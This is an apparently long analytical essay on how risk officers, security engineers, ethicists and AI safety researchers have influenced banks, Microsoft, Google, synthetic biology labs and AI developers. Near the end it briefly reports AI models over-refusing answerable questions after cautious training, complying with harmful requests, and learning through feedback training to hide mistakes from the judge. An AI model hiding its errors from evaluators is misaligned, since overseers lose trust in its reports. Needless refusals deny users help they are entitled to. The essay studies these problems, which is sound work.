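Silicon Valley Bank bought most of the bonds while it still had a chief risk officer, and had exceeded its limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, so the vacancy is at most part of the explanation. In April 2022 the bank changed its assumption about how long customers would leave their money in their accounts, which made the risk look smaller in its models although it still held the same bonds. Lehman had raised its limits instead. Bonuses for Silicon Valley Bank's executives depended on short-term earnings and share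 returns, with no adjustment for risk.

A chief risk officer could have challenged the new assumption, so leaving the post empty was a serious failure. But Lehman went ahead despite repeated objections from Antoncic, who held the same post there. Relational authority, like that of the health physicists at Eastern, might persuade a trader to reduce a position, but it is unlikely to stop a chief executive who wants the whole bank to grow. Bank E's risk officers had more control over lending because no large loan could be made until they signed it.

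## Security and reliability engineers in software companies

Lehman's risk limits didn't restrain anyone, because its managers could raise them whenever they blocked a deal. Microsoft and Google have tried to make their limits harder to ignore by having engineers agree on what would stop a release before anyone knows what will go wrong. Microsoft's rules cover security flaws, and Google's cover how much time a service spends failing.

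### How Microsoft came to stop work on Windows

Around 2000, Microsoft's security staff had little power over the teams that built its products. One of their managers, Steve Lipner (2010), recalls in *OWASP AppSec Research 2010 Keynote 2* that the company assigned three program managers to review Windows. The work later grew into training and "bug bashes", in which programmers look for flaws together. The security staff thought they had done better with Windows XP, released in October 2001.

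By then customers were angry. In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer, infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours through Microsoft's web server software. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September, and the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In December, researchers announced a flaw in Windows XP that let an attacker take over a computer remotely.

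That month Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, spent two hours explaining such flaws to Bill Gates, the company's co-founder and chairman. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Howard recalls giving Gates a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which he had co-written. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read and loved it.

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register, a technology news site, printed the memo and suggested it might be "another PR smokescreen", but Microsoft did stop work. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites the New York Times, 7,000 programmers were to halt development in February for security training. The programmers also searched the existing Windows code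 for flaws, and the security work lasted about two months.

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), written by the two security managers, reports that these "security pushes" disrupted product teams' schedules and would have been much harder without support from senior executives. The company gave up months of programming to do what its security staff wanted, which meets a strict test of influence. However, the staff had wanted it for years. The worms and the threat of losing customers gave Gates a reason to listen, and Howard and his colleagues had a plan ready when he did.

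### The Security Development Lifecycle

A halt like this is too expensive to repeat for every product, so Microsoft made the work a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle. It was mandatory for software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was meant for organisations. Games for very young children were exempt if they did not weaken the security of the computer they ran on.

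At Microsoft, each product team had a security adviser, called a "security buddy", who stayed with it from the first plans until release. The adviser reviewed plans, answered questions and warned managers early if the security work was falling behind. The central security team was small compared with Microsoft's engineering staff, and its advisers were supposed to help product teams solve their own problems. Like Eastern's biosafety officers, they left the routine work to others, but they had much more contact with the people doing it.

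During design, the team wrote a threat model, which lists what the software has to protect, how an attacker could reach it, how likely each attack is, and what would prevent it. For a photo-sharing program, the list might include private pictures as something to protect and the upload page as a way in. An attacker could upload a damaged image file that makes the program run hidden instructions. The team might then isolate the code that opens images and test it with thousands of deliberately malformed files, a technique called fuzzing. Lipner and Howard's colleagues considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the lifecycle, partly because it prevents flaws that would never appear in a count of bugs.

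Each team also set a "bug bar", a severity list that determined which flaws would block the release. Teams usually rated flaws as critical, important, moderate or low. A flaw that lets a stranger take control of a server over the internet is critical, while one that briefly slows the program might be low. Typically, a team could not release software with known critical or important flaws, and Microsoft advised teams never to relax the bar once they had set it.

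The bug bar is useful because the team sets it at the start of a project, when nobody knows which flaws will turn up or whose feature they will delay. That lets the team discuss severity fairly calmly. A week before launch, the same discussion would be about whether to miss the date. The bar still leaves room for argument, because someone has to rate each flaw, and a team under pressure has a reason to rate an "important" flaw as "moderate".

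The Final Security Review was partly a check on this. The central security team conducted it two to six months before the software was finished. Reviewers questioned the product team, tried to break into major products, and re-examined bugs that the team had classed as security problems and then reclassified as harmless. If they found many flaws of the same kind, the product team was supposed to fix the cause, which could take much longer than patching the flaws.

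Lipner and Howard write that the review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". Under Microsoft's later guidance, an adviser who could not reach a compromise with a product team could hold up a release by withholding approval. The team then had to meet the requirements or take the dispute to senior executives, who could overrule the adviser. The security staff's most visible early success was changing what Microsoft shipped, rather than delaying a release. The review of Windows Server 2003 had a large effect on its default settings, and Microsoft left the web server that Code Red had attacked switched off unless a customer chose to install it.

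### Did the software get safer?

In *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack pointed out soon after Gates's memo that progress on security is harder to measure than progress on features. The usual measure is the number of vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could use, that people report after a product's release. Microsoft published these comparisons:

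| Products compared | Period after release | Older product | Product built under the lifecycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP and Windows Vista | 1 year | 119 | 66 |
| SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005 | 3 years | 34 | 3 |

These are Microsoft's own counts, and other things changed between the products. Many customers avoided Vista, which gave attackers and researchers less reason to study it. Researchers were also turning to browser add-ons and other companies' programs. Flaws that Microsoft found and quietly fixed would not appear in either column. On the other hand, more people were looking for flaws in 2007 than in 2002, which should have pushed the later counts up.

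The web server is stronger evidence that the security push helped, because attackers had shown so much interest in it. In the two years after the 2003 version came out, Microsoft issued one security bulletin for it, about a component that was not installed by default. But the push did not catch every flaw. Windows Server 2003 still contained the one behind Blaster, a worm that spread around the world in August 2003.

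Lipner and Howard call it "premature" to claim conclusively that the lifecycle worked, though their conclusion a few pages later is more confident. The lifecycle probably reduced flaws, since changes in researchers' interests seem unlikely to explain a 91% drop in a database product. It is unclear how much of the Vista improvement the lifecycle explains.

### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

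Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle suited software that had a new release every few years. It worked less well for online services, which engineers may change every day, because there was no natural point for a review lasting months. In 2014 Microsoft broke up its Trustworthy Computing group and moved the staff into other divisions. Something similar had happened, less quietly, to NASA's early reliability office.

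In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, a secret code its systems use to create the digital passes that let people into their accounts. The key was intended for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open government and company accounts too.

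The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the key the intruders used dated from 2016 and that Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Engineers had replaced such keys by hand but stopped after a large cloud outage in 2021, and Microsoft did not finish the automatic system that was supposed to take over. Nothing warned staff that a key was getting old.

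The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. It used an alert it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which depended on logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers had got the key, then realised it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation. It corrected the post six months after publishing it, following repeated questions from the Board. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the key had been stolen.

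The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and wrote that the company had "drifted away" from the principles in Gates's memo. It advised Microsoft to consider putting off new features until security had improved substantially, which is close to what Gates had ordered in 2002.

An investigation that starts from a disaster will always find decisions that look bad. The Board partly addressed this problem by also interviewing Microsoft's main competitors, and it found that they had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had redesigned its systems after the same hackers attacked it in 2009, and it replaced its keys automatically where possible. It seems Microsoft could have prevented the theft by taking measures its competitors had been willing to take.

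### Paying executives for security

Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. In *Security above all else* (2024), published a month after the Board's report, the company promised to base part of its senior leaders' pay on meeting security milestones. According to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*, a third of the "individual performance" part of each bonus would depend on a review by the board of directors, with input from an independent third party.

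Security made up a small part of the pay of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in the year to June 2025. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), it determined 10% of his cash bonus. His target bonus was $7.5 million, and the directors scored him at 140% of target for security, out of a possible 200%, so he earned about $1.05 million for it. He also had a salary of $2.5 million and stock awards with a target value of $50 million, so security accounted for $750,000 of a target package of $60 million, or 1.25%. For stock awards that matured that year, the year's goals were all for revenue growth.

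The directors justified the score mostly by the effort Microsoft had made. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts this effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, and calls the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. In *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, the technology writer Paul Thurrott rejected a similar claim because Microsoft had halted development of its main products in 2002 but not this time.

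Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), which has the latest results, lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. According to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*, the November 2025 report covered 28 objectives, so ten are unaccounted for if the list has not changed. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that 99.97% of combinations of user and device now have a login method that resists phishing, and that the company has removed 1.4 million unused apps. These are real precautions, since old apps and weak logins are common ways in, but the results don't measure how often attackers get in.

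### Google's error budget

Microsoft's engineers stopped replacing keys because of an outage, a kind of failure that customers notice within minutes. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have a rule for deciding how much downtime to accept.

Most outages follow a change to the software. Ben Treynor Sloss, who started Google's first reliability team in 2003, put the share at roughly 70%. Developers want to release new features quickly, while reliability engineers, who get woken up when something breaks, prefer fewer releases. Without a rule for when to release, the two groups argue about every launch.

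Google's solution was to decide in advance how unreliable a service may be. If the company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service may fail for the other 0.1%, which is called the error budget. In a 30-day month, that is 43.2 minutes.

| Promised availability | Failure allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |

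Suppose a faulty release takes the service with the 99.9% target down for 25 minutes. Later in the month, another makes a quarter of requests fail for an hour, which counts as 15 minutes of downtime. The team has 3.2 minutes of allowed downtime left. If it uses those up, new releases stop until the service is back within its target, and developers work on reliability instead.

Both sides give something up. The reliability engineers stop demanding perfection, which users would hardly notice because their own phones and internet connections fail more often than a good service does. They also can't object to a risky launch while there is budget left. Google's engineers even shut down an internal system called Chubby for short periods when it has been too reliable, so that other teams don't come to depend on it never failing.

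In return, developers accept that their releases will be frozen if they break too much. This gives them a reason to test carefully and try changes on a few users first, without the reliability team telling them to. Both teams can see the same count, so developers know that a freeze is based on that count rather than a colleague's opinion of their work. Releases go ahead by default until the allowed minutes of downtime run out, after which they wait by default.

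An example policy that Google published in 2018 still allows urgent repairs and security fixes during a freeze, and a team may continue releasing if a company-wide network failure used up its budget. If the two sides disagree about the budget calculation or how to respond to it, the chief technology officer decides. An executive also makes the final decision at Microsoft and NASA, but here the executive has to overrule a written policy to let the release go ahead.

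Managers could also weaken the rule by lowering the promise. Changing it from 99.9% to 99.5% would raise the monthly budget from 43.2 minutes to 216. There is little public evidence of how often managers at Google do this or waive a freeze, since most descriptions of error budgets come from engineers who helped design them and who recommend them.

### Failures that are too rare to count

An error budget works because small failures are frequent. A team that gets careless will usually cause some minutes of downtime within weeks, and the company freezes new releases while the damage is still minor. Nobody is badly hurt if a photo service is down for half an hour, so the company can accept the outage and learn from it.

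A catastrophe gives no such warning. If a company would tolerate one disastrous failure in 1,000 years, but the true risk is one in 10 years, there is still a 59% chance that five years will pass without a disaster. During that time the budget would look untouched and every release would go ahead. A disaster would then use up a thousand years' allowance at once, and stopping the next release would not undo the damage.

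The hackers who stole Microsoft's key had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, but the email service kept working, so the intrusion would not have counted against an availability budget. Replacing the key might have caused an outage if something had gone wrong, so a team judged only by downtime would have had a reason to keep the old one.

For rare disasters, it makes more sense to base the halt on something that happens earlier and is easier to observe. The bug bar, for example, blocks a release over a flaw that nobody has exploited yet. Microsoft could have had a similar rule that stopped other work when a key passed its retirement date. The Board concluded that an alert for ageing keys would have prevented this key from working in 2023. Anthropic's scaling policy likewise ties its safeguards to what a model can do, before the model has caused any harm. Choosing the right warning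 sign is difficult because the company has not seen the disaster it is trying to prevent.

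## Social scientists inside synthetic biology

Unlike Microsoft's security advisers, who could read the code they reviewed, the ethicists and social scientists who joined large biology projects usually couldn't do the biology, and biologists were often unsure what to ask of them. The first big programme of this kind was part of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, which ran from 1990 to 2003. Its American funders set aside 3–5% of their annual genome budgets for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI).

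ELSI researchers studied questions such as who should see a person's genetic test results and whether insurers might misuse them. Critics complained that this work dealt with the consequences of the science without affecting how the science was done. The anthropologist Anthony Stavrianakis writes in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (2015) that people who designed later projects thought ELSI researchers had come in too late and stayed outside the laboratory, where they could only point out issues and give advice.

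The description is accurate, but it is less clear that this was a fault. Reading a genome does little harm in itself, so most of the ethical problems lay in later uses. The programme's supporters credit it with contributing to a 2008 American law against genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers. The criticism applies more strongly to synthetic biology, which redesigns living things, because choices made in the laboratory may matter more there.

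### A research division for anthropologists

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) opened in 2006. The University of California, Berkeley, led the center, whose partners included Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The National Science Foundation gave it about $23.3 million and required it to study ethics, security and the social side of its work.

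Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, led this research and named it Human Practices. It was one of SynBERC's four research divisions, so the anthropologists formally had the same standing as the engineers. According to the centre's own description, OpenWetWare's *SynBERC:Human Practice*, the other three divisions worked on making biology an engineering discipline. Human Practices studied how economic, political and cultural forces might shape synthetic biology, and how the field might affect security, health and welfare.

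Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett wanted to do more than ELSI had done. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, they argued that collaboration takes more than observation, advice or oversight, and requires people to adjust their basic work habits. One of their guiding ideas was "flourishing". Balmer and Bulpin, reviewing Rabinow and Bennett's 2012 book *Designing Human Practices*, explain that this covered courage, friendship and justice as well as physical well-being. Rabinow's group wanted to ask what habits people learned by working in a laboratory, as well as questions a conventional ethicist might ask, such as whether a modified bacterium could escape.

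Bennett (2011), in *Bio-fabrication*, a doctoral thesis that Rabinow supervised, wrote that funders brought in the human sciences to deal with ethics, security and, "frankly, public relations". Bennett also directed Human Practices at the BIOFAB, a related facility that tried to make standard DNA parts. One of its two directors said in public that Bennett's job was to keep the bioengineers "from slipping into nerd rapture". The other said more privately that he wanted Bennett around only because "it was useful". Neither director had a clear idea of what an ethics programme would look like, except that it should be practical.

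The group looked closely at everyday virtues and vices in the laboratory, such as care, negligence and self-justification. Bennett acknowledges that biologists and other social scientists found this "trivial, irritating, and beside the point".

### How Rabinow lost the leadership

GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), a reprint of a New York Times article by Jennifer Gollan, is the best source for both sides of the quarrel that followed. Rabinow feared that someone could obtain harmless-looking stretches of DNA and build a deadly virus from them. He said he had proposed practical ways to improve security and preparedness, and that SynBERC had largely ignored them. Jay Keasling, the centre's director, called the idea of a terrorist ordering customised sequences from a company "kind of far-fetched". SynBERC said that its DNA and proteins were the same as those biologists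 had used since the 1970s. This reply was about SynBERC's own experiments, but Rabinow was worried about what other people could do with the methods.

They also disagreed about whether Rabinow had done his job. Keasling said Rabinow had neither explained what he wanted to do nor done it. Kevin Costa, the centre's administrative director, said Rabinow never produced a practical handbook that scientists or companies could understand. Companies in the project had asked for advice on talking to the public after a disaster, and Costa said they never got it. Rabinow replied that his work was not hard to understand and that a public communication plan was not his responsibility.

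In March 2010 the National Science Foundation reported that some of SynBERC's work on security and risk seemed "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental". It said progress would require new leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011, and three of his doctoral students also left. He told Gollan he had begun to worry about "how profoundly irresponsible these guys are".

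The funder complained that the group had done too little about security, which suggests this was more than scientists getting rid of a critic. Bennett's thesis partly supports the funder. It explains that the group chose to concentrate on questions other than risk, partly because nobody could calculate the odds of a disaster that had never happened. He was right about the odds, but people can prepare for a disaster without knowing them, as Microsoft did with its bug bar.

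Bennett blames the failure mainly on unequal power and status, along with what biologists and social scientists had each been trained to do and not do. The group could examine the biologists' habits, he writes, but it could not get the biologists to work on them. When SynBERC's research director regretted that the experiment had not succeeded, Bennett "vehemently disagreed", because it had shown what the obstacles were. That is a reasonable way to judge anthropology, but it would count almost any outcome as a success, and it doesn't help a funder that wanted better security.

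Costa said the biologists were looking to Rabinow to lead, while Rabinow was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. This may be the most convincing explanation, because it does not require either side to have acted in bad faith. The evidence is lopsided, though, because Rabinow and his students wrote at length about what happened, while the other side's account consists mostly of remarks to a reporter. The foundation declined to discuss the details.

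The quarrel also made things harder for social scientists elsewhere. Balmer and Bulpin report that some synthetic biologists thought the 2012 book was deliberately obscure, and others called it an undignified airing of dirty laundry. Rabinow's name came to stand for scientists' worries about what the human sciences were doing in their field.

### The parts social scientists were given

British funders also insisted on including social scientists in synthetic biology. In *Taking Roles in Interdisciplinary Collaborations*, Andrew Balmer, Jane Calvert and colleagues (2015) described the roles others expected them to play in these projects. Some scientists wanted them to speak for the public or help with public relations, while others cast them as critics.

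The first two roles, speaking for the public and helping with public relations, belong to the service mode of interdisciplinary work. A sociologist who speaks for the public saves the biologists from having to ask it themselves. One who helps with public relations joins after the scientists have decided what to make, and tries to get people to accept it. Ethics teams at technology companies can end up with the same job.

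A critic who can't delay an experiment or withhold a signature may also be performing a service, even though criticism sounds like the antagonistic mode. A project that has appointed a critic expects objections and can listen to them politely without changing anything. It can even cite the critic's presence as proof that it takes the issues seriously.

Balmer and colleagues were describing their own experience, so their paper can't show how common each role was. In *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations* (2016), they later advised collaborators to experiment together, take risks, reflect together, talk openly about goals they don't share, and be good neighbours. Talking openly about such goals might have helped SynBERC in 2006, when the funder, the companies and the anthropologists all expected different things. But all five rules depend on goodwill, and none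 gives social scientists a say in what the laboratory does.

### Fisher's laboratory studies

The best evidence that embedding can work comes from Erik Fisher, who spent 33 months in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. His questions there led a researcher to change materials, and the yields were better. Fisher then tried to find out whether other people could get similar results elsewhere, and in much less time.

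His Socio-Technical Integration Research project, known as STIR, coordinated 30 studies in laboratories in 13 countries. In each one a social scientist or humanities scholar joined a laboratory, ideally for 12 weeks. Fisher gave these visitors a one-page form to go through with the researchers, but left them free to try other methods. Eleven of the studies used the form often, eleven used it only occasionally, and eight did not use it. The form had four boxes:

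- opportunity: the decision the researcher faces
- considerations: whatever bears on that decision
- alternatives: the other things the researcher could do
- outcomes: what the researcher chose

The visitors asked about whatever the researcher was deciding that week instead of bringing a list of ethical topics, and the researcher was free to ignore anything that came up. Many researchers began by denying that they made decisions at all, including one laboratory director who told a visitor, "We don't really make decisions around here".

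In Fisher's project report, published on the grants database Grantome, 93% of the studies found that researchers came to see their work differently, and 66% recorded practical changes to procedures or research directions. The results depended heavily on whether the visitor used the form. Converted from percentages into numbers of studies, they were:

| | Studies | Recorded discussion of social questions | Recorded changes in practice |
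|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor used the form | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Visitor did not use it | 8 | 4 | 0 |

A gap this large would almost never arise by chance, but the form may not have caused it. The visitors chose whether to use the form, and it must have been easier to use in laboratories where people were already willing to talk. The visitors also recorded the results of their own visits. Laboratories change their procedures all the time, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. A fairer test would have assigned the form at random and included some laboratories with no visitor.

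The changes were mostly small. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) reports that one laboratory started a newsletter for patients. In another, several people went back to wearing lab coats after a visitor's presentation set off an argument about safety. One had been meaning to do so but expected to "raise some eyebrows", much as the careful doctoral student did in Evans and Silbey's laboratory. A researcher elsewhere was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. After finding nothing in the wet part of the cycle, he switched to the dry part and found a good deal.

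The change benefited the detergent study, so it is weak evidence of influence. A dispute over waste is stronger evidence. A visitor asked a researcher how his laboratory disposed of nanomaterials, and the researcher called the conversation "a waste of time" because it was slowing him down. Soon afterwards he stopped putting the material in the ordinary rubbish and called a meeting about whether it was hazardous. The group could not decide.

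A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that some of the changes had "stuck" and others had not. He thought the lasting ones were those that fitted a student's own research interests.

Stavrianakis, one of the students who left SynBERC with Rabinow, also took part in Fisher's project, and he thought this limit was built into the project. Fisher wanted to disprove the idea that social scientists slow research down, so the method favoured changes that scientists would welcome. In a Basel laboratory, Stavrianakis went through the form with a biologist who was trying to produce an ingredient for a new antibiotic. Few drug companies were investing in antibiotics, and under "alternatives" the biologist suggested approaching cosmetics companies, because the drug also worked against acne. Stavrianakis typed up the form and gave him a copy, hoping it would prompt further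 thought. About a week later, the biologist said a large drug company had hired him.

The biologist's reasoning went onto the form unchallenged. Fisher could fairly reply that laboratories would soon stop admitting a visitor who challenged every decision. He also held his own project to a demanding standard. When a colleague presented a case in which a researcher had reflected on the ethics of using a human gene, Fisher asked whether anything had happened as a result.

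Smolka and Fisher (2023) have since adapted the method in *Testing Reflexive Practitioner Dialogues* so that scientists can use it among themselves, because collaboration with social scientists faces too many institutional barriers. More laboratories may be willing to try this version, but they lose the outsider who asks why they work the way they do.

### What the collaborators lacked

Both projects had a kind of mandate, but it only gave them access. SynBERC's funder required research on ethics and security, and laboratories had invited Fisher's visitors. The health physicists at Eastern did useful chores for researchers and also belonged to an office that issued licences, so a laboratory that refused to deal with them could have lost its radioactive materials. Fisher's visitors could also help researchers, but a researcher who ignored them faced no such penalty.

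Ethical review has had power over biology where the law requires approval. After the Tuskegee scandal, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, Congress passed a law that led to today's system of review boards. An American university can't start most federally funded experiments on people until a board has approved them. Researchers complain that the boards are slow and too focused on paperwork, but they still submit their plans. Rabinow's group had no comparable power over SynBERC's grants, experiments or publications. The National Science Foundation had power over the funding, and its clearest intervention was to ask for a new head of Human Practices.

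The group also lacked a shared artifact that the biologists needed. The handbook might have become one, or a procedure for screening DNA orders, which would have addressed Rabinow's fear. Suppliers agreed on such a procedure in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. A supplier compares each order with the DNA of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Screening can miss an order that someone splits between several companies, but it gives biologists, suppliers and security officials something specific to improve.

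Rabinow's term, "human practices", has been more successful than his group. Endy had helped found iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms, and its judges now award medals partly for human practices. Teams have to explain whom their project might affect and how they took those people into account. Some students presumably write what they think the judges want to read, but they still have to address the question to win the medal.

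## Safety work that developers adopted, from human feedback to model cards

Safety researchers at AI developers gave their colleagues a tool they needed, which Rabinow's anthropologists never did for the biologists. The tool was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way to train a model on people's judgments of its output. The researchers wanted AI systems to act as people intend, and OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

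### How training on human feedback works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gets a numerical reward for good results. This works well for a game that keeps score. But nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg well, and a program trained on a poor formula may score highly without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, suggested learning the reward from people instead. The team included safety researchers from both OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei. Their method has three steps:

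1. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict which clip people will pick.
3. The first program trains by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model.

The reward model gives each clip a score. If clip A scores *a* and clip B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that chance is 73%. If people keep choosing B, training raises B's score and lowers A's until the predictions match their choices. People keep judging new clips while the program trains, because otherwise it may find behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

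Contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison. After about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot could do a backflip, a movement that would have been hard to define in a formula. The result mattered because, as Christiano later recalled, most researchers he had spoken to before 2017 thought human judgments were too expensive to train AI on.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, to predict the next word in text from the internet. It often failed to follow instructions, because continuing a text is a different task from doing what a user asks. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to help fix this. The contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers used these rankings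 to train a reward model, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

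The contractors judged how well the models handled the kind of requests OpenAI's customers made, so their preference for the small model doesn't mean it had more knowledge than the large one. Many of those requests came from people already trying an early InstructGPT. The contractors had also supplied the preferences the small model was trained on, although contractors who had no part in the training preferred it about as often.

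The safety gains were mixed. InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when doing so could cause harm. When researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but collected the data slightly differently, and it credited human feedback with large reductions in harmful and untruthful answers. It also admitted that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

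InstructGPT let safety researchers test their method on a real product and see where it failed, and it gave OpenAI a model that customers found much more useful. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for OpenAI's customers, alignment was a better investment than larger models. A capabilities team could accept that argument without sharing the safety researchers' worries about dangerous AI.

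Safety researchers could read the contractors' rankings as evidence of what people value, while product managers could read the same rankings as evidence of what customers would pay for.

Training with human feedback lowered InstructGPT's scores on some standard tests, a drop that researchers call an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues removed most of it by mixing the original next-word training back in. They warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax. OpenAI gave up very little to use human feedback, so, judged strictly, its adoption is weak evidence of influence.

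### The charge that it sped up commercial AI

Some people in the AI safety community think this work did more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued that human feedback was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT's effect on the industry was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. If he is right, the work reduced the time available to make AI safe, even though the researchers behind it wanted more.

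Christiano defended the work on human feedback in early 2023, arguing that researchers have to try simple methods before they can make progress on harder problems, such as judging work that people can't easily check. Several more ambitious safety proposals also depend on learning a reward from human judgments. He thought developers would have adopted human feedback eventually anyway, and that holding it back would only have made later progress more sudden.

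He also thought that human feedback had contributed little to ChatGPT's success. He said that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that the public was mostly reacting to a free, convenient chat window and to several years of progress it had not noticed.

The InstructGPT results count against Christiano's claim about imitation. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model that had only learned to imitate good answers. That is a clear advantage, although it doesn't show how much customers would have paid for it. His claim that others would have developed the method is more convincing, since researchers had been experimenting with human ratings for years. But as Christiano pointed out in the same debate, doing something sooner can matter a lot.

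Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than their arguments suggest. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion for 2023, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2–5%. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and his own work from 2017 to 2020 by perhaps a few days. Habryka replied that the extra money was more dangerous than most AI investment because more of it went directly towards building very powerful AI. These figures are all guesses, and Christiano was judging the effect of his own work.

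As of 2026, training on feedback is routine in building chatbots, and AI models often provide some of that feedback. Safety researchers generally regard this training as useful but not enough. It rewards answers that look good to the judge, so a model can learn to hide its mistakes from the judge. Good behaviour in training also doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar situations, which is one reason developers filter and monitor what their models do.

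### Safety researchers and the race to larger models

Safety-minded researchers also helped make language models much larger. Amodei, who oversaw safety work at OpenAI, wanted a model good enough to discuss human values with people, but early models were too weak. In January 2020 he and several colleagues published "scaling laws" showing that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters.

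According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should build a bigger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that the company would have a lead over less careful competitors and time to make the model safe. He wanted to train it on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer from Microsoft, when a few dozen chips still counted as a lot. Some colleagues wanted to proceed more gradually. The result was GPT-3. Tom Brown, who had also worked on the 2017 human feedback study, was the first author of the paper describing it.

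The plan depended on keeping the lead, but by June 2020 OpenAI had published the scaling laws and opened GPT-3 to outside developers. DeepMind then put more resources into large language models. Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT alarmed them.

Safety researchers don't deserve all the blame for this. The transformer, the design behind these models, came from Google researchers with no particular interest in AI safety, and Alec Radford built the first GPT model at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to safety. Larger models also gave safety researchers more realistic systems to study. Still, Amodei's group made a safety argument for going faster, which influenced OpenAI's plans much more than the argument for going gradually did.

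### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

When one method serves both safety and sales, it is hard to tell which kind of progress a company is reporting. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this problem in developers' tests in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on capability matched their ranking on safety tests, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

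| Safety test | What a good score reflects | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

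For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests, have a correlation of about 0.82. So a developer could train a larger model, do no safety work, and report better results on ETHICS or TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They criticise Google DeepMind for presenting as a safety result its score on bias questions that the test's creators had included only for comparison. Scores on those questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

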